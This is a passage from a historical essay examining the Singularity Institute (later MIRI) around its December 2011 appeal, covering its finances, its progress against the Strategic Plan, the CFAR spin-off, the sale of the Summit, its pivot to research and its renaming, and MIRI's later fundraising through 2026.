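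Two other kinds of support don't count as diversification. By December 2011 Google had raised its gift of free search advertising from $10,000 to $40,000 a month. That is $480,000 a year, about half of the institute's 2011 revenue, but the institute could spend it only on advertisements. The Summit's corporate sponsors may have brought in cash, but they were supporting a conference, and the institute already had sponsors in 2011.

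The institute's Form 990s, the annual returns that American charities file with the tax authorities, give a rough test of the result:

| Source of revenue | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $664,211 (70.2%) | $1,006,055 (61.6%) |
| Programmes | $282,134 (29.8%) | $295,086 (18.1%) |
| Sales of assets | $0 | $332,324 (20.3%) |
| Total, including interest | $946,356 | $1,633,946 |

Excluding asset sales, contributions made up about 77% of the institute's revenue in 2012, a larger share than the year before. Their share of total revenue fell only because of those sales, which were most likely the sale of the Summit.

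Total contributions also don't show how many people gave. In *SIAI—An Examination*, Reinhart had hoped for a broader donor base, though he noted that it was already improving. Contributions grew by about half in 2012, which was a success, but the institute still relied heavily on large donors. One commenter on the December 2012 appeal reported giving $20,000 on top of $110,000 earlier in the year, which together would be about 13% of the year's contributions. Another donor failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders. There is little evidence that the institute found new kinds of funders in 2012.

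### How Muehlhauser graded the Strategic Plan

In July 2012, nearly a year after the institute published its Strategic Plan, Muehlhauser reviewed all twenty of the plan's goals. He did not rate them on a scale, but his comments are fairly easy to sort. He described about eleven goals as met or on track, including the Summit, recruiting researchers, academic publications and better contact with donors. He thought the launch of CFAR was perhaps the most impressive of all. Another five were partly done or only started, including the transparency goals and an orientation for new staff.

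The institute had done little or nothing on the other four. It had done little to estimate the current level of AI risk, and Muehlhauser wished he'd had the money to hire a researcher for this. It had not applied for grants. It had done little to reach the wider public, and Yudkowsky's books on rationality were on hold until a professional author was free to work on them. One reader called this the only part of the review that really disappointed them. The Strategic Plan had listed finishing the books among the things the institute could do without any growth in fundraising. The fourth was solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, which Muehlhauser said he had never expected to be doing by the end of 2012.

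Overall, he judged that the institute was "a bit behind where I hoped we'd be by now", largely because it had put so much into CFAR. In the same month MIRI told donors that it had achieved "most of the near-term goals" in the plan. Eleven out of twenty is a majority, so the claim is defensible, and it is stronger if the goals he considered long-term are excluded. However, the Strategic Plan set no timetable for its goals, so the institute could decide afterwards which ones had been near-term, as it did when it counted grant applications as long-term.

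The count also gives every goal the same weight. The plan's first strategy was to solve research problems in Friendly AI and related fields, and of the four goals under it, Muehlhauser treated only recruitment as clearly met. Most of the successes were in outreach and administration. He was open about this, writing that supporters were understandably anxious to see the institute move from building a movement to doing research, and that he had been fighting for the change since he became director. His review, posted publicly on LessWrong, is a much better guide to the year than the fundraising page, which gave a rosier picture.

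By December 2012 the Singularity Institute was telling donors it had achieved "most of the goals" in the plan, leaving out the qualifier "near-term". Yudkowsky had still not started the open-problems series.

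## Larger changes in 2012 that the summary did not list

The summary's six plans did not include CFAR, which had taken up much of the institute's effort. They also did not include four other changes that came within about thirteen months of the appeal: the institute lost its president, sold its conference, declared that it would concentrate on research and took a new name. The institute already intended some of these changes in December 2011.

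### From "Rationality Org" to CFAR

In its Strategic Plan of August 2011, the Singularity Institute wrote that it could hand rationality training to another organisation and so focus on Friendly AI research. The new organisation was already a legal entity by then. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates its articles of incorporation to 18 July 2011, during the Boot Camp, when it was called the Feynman Foundation. In 2019 a LessWrong reader asked, in *Was CFAR always intended to be a distinct organization from MIRI*, whether the founders had planned a separate organisation from the start. Someone who arrived in early 2012 replied that it was already the plan by then. Another person had the impression that the plan was less settled during the first camp, when it wasn't clear that the experiment would work.

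The spin-off was already a firm plan when the appeal went out. In MIRI's report for December 2011, Muehlhauser explained that doing both AI risk research and rationality education confused people about what the institute was. Anna Salamon and Yudkowsky were planning a "Rationality Org" and testing lessons on groups of people. They expected to launch it in late 2012 or early 2013, and hoped it would bring significant money to existential risk work. The appeal most likely omitted the spin-off because the institute had carried its list of plans over from July. A donor impressed by the two camps among the accomplishments would not have learned from the appeal that the institute meant to stop running them.

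By January 2012 the project had become the "Rationality Group", and Salamon had made one trial hire. That March, Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012) announced two three-day camps, in May and June, and an eight-day camp in July. The short camps cost $650 and the long one $1,500, including meals and a shared room. Salamon warned that these prices were too low to sustain the camps. Each camp took about five full-time staff more than a month to prepare, and most of them were paid $3,000 a month. A retreat centre charged around $90 to $115 per person per night. With two dozen participants staying four nights, a three-day camp would have lost roughly $8,000 to $10,000.

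As evidence that the camps worked, Salamon offered an anonymous exit survey from the 2011 Minicamp. On a scale from zero to ten, participants gave a median answer of 10 when asked whether they were glad they had come, and 7.5 when asked whether their lives would go significantly differently as a result. Some readers thought the announcement resembled an advertisement for a self-help seminar, and one asked to see the negative comments, which Salamon then posted. An exit survey mostly measures how much people enjoyed themselves. By July 2012 CFAR had started a better test, a one-year randomised study comparing participants in the June camp with a control group.

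The institute announced the name Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in May. In its July 2012 appeal, MIRI finally listed the spin-off as a plan and let donors earmark gifts for CFAR, promising to spend all other donations on its own research and outreach. CFAR ran five workshops in 2012, including the camp for young mathematicians, and held a separate fundraiser that winter. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), CFAR was by then a charity running entirely on its own funding. If so, the change was very recent, because Yudkowsky had written only weeks earlier that the institute was giving CFAR money and would probably lend it more.

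### Vassar's departure and the sale of the Summit

Michael Vassar officially left the presidency in January 2012 to work on a medical company. The institute must have known he was leaving when it published the summary, because Muehlhauser had taken charge in November and MIRI later dated Vassar's resignation to more than a year before January 2013. The company launched in early 2013 as MetaMed, which searched the medical literature for individual patients. It somewhat resembled the Persistent Problems Group, Vassar's earlier idea for sorting through confusing research.

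Vassar stayed on the board. In a belated appreciation, Muehlhauser credited him with nearly doubling the budget between 2009 and 2011 and with building a community in New York that produced several staff members, including Carl Shulman and Amy Willey. Muehlhauser also thanked him for making the Summit valuable enough to sell.

In late 2011, Singularity University, a Californian organisation that taught business leaders and others about new technology, first approached the institute about buying the Summit. The deal closed a year later. The approach may have come before or just after the appeal, but there is no sign that the institute had decided to sell by then. Its Strategic Plan called for continuing the Summit and perhaps expanding it abroad, and in December 2011 Willey was exploring a European edition. The institute could hardly have told donors about an unfinished negotiation, and it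 kept its promise to hold the 2012 Summit before handing the conference over.

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced that it was acquiring the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the singularity.org domain. It planned to expand the Summit to cover eight subjects, only one of which was AI and robotics. The institute would still co-produce the Summit in some later years. Willey and Michael Anissimov, who had both worked on the Summit, left the staff around the turn of the year, partly because of the sale.

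The sale also led the institute to leave its redesigned website at singularity.org, one of the main things the 2011 winter fundraiser had paid for. By March 2013 it had moved to another new site at a different address. The redesigned site had lasted about eight months, though some of the work presumably carried over.

According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the proceeds from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than daily operations. Neither side published the price. If it was the $332,324 the institute reported from asset sales in 2012, it would have been enough to pay four people Yudkowsky's salary for a year, but only a small fraction of what the staff thought a full Friendly AI project might need.

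### The move to research

Muehlhauser called the changes of December 2012 the biggest shift in the institute's operations since it founded the Summit in 2006. He wrote that for twelve years it had mainly built a movement to gather supporters and potential researchers, and that it could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Qualified people were available if the institute could afford to hire them, and according to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), a much larger share of the money it raised in 2013 would go to research.

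Muehlhauser had long wanted this change, but the institute does not seem to have settled the timing by December 2011. According to MIRI's report for January 2012, the staff spent dozens of hours that month debating which futures the institute should try to bring about and how, and at one point consulted more than a dozen mathematicians. Under the Strategic Plan, the institute was also to hold research workshops only if fundraising grew by $500,000.

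The institute held its first such workshop at its Berkeley office in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Christiano, Herreshoff and Barasz spent a week on one open problem. The institute mostly wanted to learn how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable at all, and saw only a small chance of a significant result.

MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) describes what the four found. An AI that reasons about its own reasoning needs a way to express which of its statements are true. The logician Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, because it could then construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". The four replaced true and false with probabilities. Suppose a system knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, and let G be the sentence "the probability of G is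 less than 1/2". If the system gave G a probability below 1/2, it would be certain of this, and therefore of G, so the probability would have to be 1. If it gave G a probability above 1/2, it would be certain that G was false, so the probability would have to be 0. The only consistent value is exactly 1/2, which avoids the paradox because the system is never certain of the exact values of its own probabilities.

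The group hoped that a similar method would get around Löb's theorem, but had not yet tried it. They wrote up the main result in 2013 as "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", matching the low end of their estimate of one to three papers.

The institute changed its name on 30 January 2013. It had agreed to do so as part of the sale, to avoid confusion with Singularity University, and nothing suggests that it had planned the change in 2011. MIRI (2013) reports that researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had advised a general one because an organisation's activities can change. "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" addressed both concerns and included the word "research".

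### Whether the institute needed CFAR

One donor who read the Singularity Institute's December 2012 appeal had heard that the institute wanted people to give to CFAR, and did not see why, since an institute devoted to technical work should need CFAR less than before. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that CFAR "really really needs to succeed" for the institute to be viable in the long term. He expected CFAR to find its own donors eventually, and thought that people who cared mainly about existential risk should then support the institute. For the moment CFAR was young and had very little money, and he guessed that an extra dollar would do somewhat more good there.

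He thought that giving to CFAR and giving to the institute were about equally good, once he took into account that the institute was deliberately giving CFAR slightly too little in the hope that it would learn to raise its own funds. He added that a gift of $2,000 would still affect how much each organisation received, because the institute supported CFAR in round sums and would not adjust them for a donation of that size. Muehlhauser advised giving to whichever organisation the donor found more exciting. When someone asked whether he really believed this, he replied that the world was too uncertain to say which did more good, and that most people would give more to a cause that excited them. The puzzled donor gave $250 to the institute.

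Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky had no plan that did not depend on CFAR. He said he had backup plans, but they tended to look like founding CFAR again. He had spent years trying to build the institute before LessWrong started to work, and he knew of no other good way to find enough money and researchers. When asked whether money or researchers mattered more, he conceded that he had tried less hard to find researchers. He suspected that with enough money he could simply identify the right people and talk to them, but he had never tried it.

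This concession weakens his argument considerably. If money could have solved the recruiting problem, the institute needed donors, and training people to reason better is an indirect way to find them. His claim is also in tension with the announcement that the movement was already large enough, though a community large enough to start a research programme can still be too small to expand it.

Later events support him more on researchers than on money. In 2015 CFAR ran a summer programme that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, understood to have been relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. In December 2016 CFAR made AI safety its focus and compared its reorganisation with the institute's move from "chaos" to a clear structure under Muehlhauser. But in 2020 CFAR stopped its regular work for a sabbatical during the pandemic, and MIRI went on to receive its largest gifts without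 depending on income from CFAR's workshops.

### After 2012

The move to research produced results quickly. By the summer of 2013, MIRI had released six papers and held a second workshop, with a third under way (MIRI 2013). At the second, Patrick LaVictoire and others studied programs that can read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Earlier programs of this kind could recognise only exact copies of themselves, but the new ones cooperated with any program that they could prove would cooperate with them. MIRI also published "Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism", a bare-bones version of the argument it had promised donors in 2011. MIRI was still advertising for someone to write grant applications, and expected that recruiting a full Friendly AI team would take several years.

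Technical research remained the main work until about 2022, when MIRI turned to warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. MIRI (2025) describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 onwards, which is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's account of twelve years spent mostly on building a movement. In a sense MIRI has gone back to outreach, on a much larger scale. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, the year Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of its remaining research concerns how governments could halt the development of superintelligence.

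That December, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. The appeal credited a $1.6 million match to the Survival and Flourishing Fund without saying whose money it was. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names the funder as Jaan Tallinn. Of the $1,607,000 for MIRI, it lists $1,392,000 as a one-for-one matching pledge and $215,000 as an earlier award, which may have carried the same condition. Fifteen years after the Tallinn–Evans challenge, Tallinn was again matching winter donations, and this time MIRI told donors that it would lose the grant money if they did not match it. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1,802,437, enough to claim the whole match. Edwin Evans and János Kramár, a Research Associate in 2012, were among the larger donors.

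The $3.4 million total was MIRI's best fundraising result but only 57% of its goal. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million to meet the goal, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence, with a film for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomed the effort but doubted that it would persuade newcomers, because the film appeals to the fear of extinction without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Another LessWrong user thought the film was fine, since many people already distrust AI companies.
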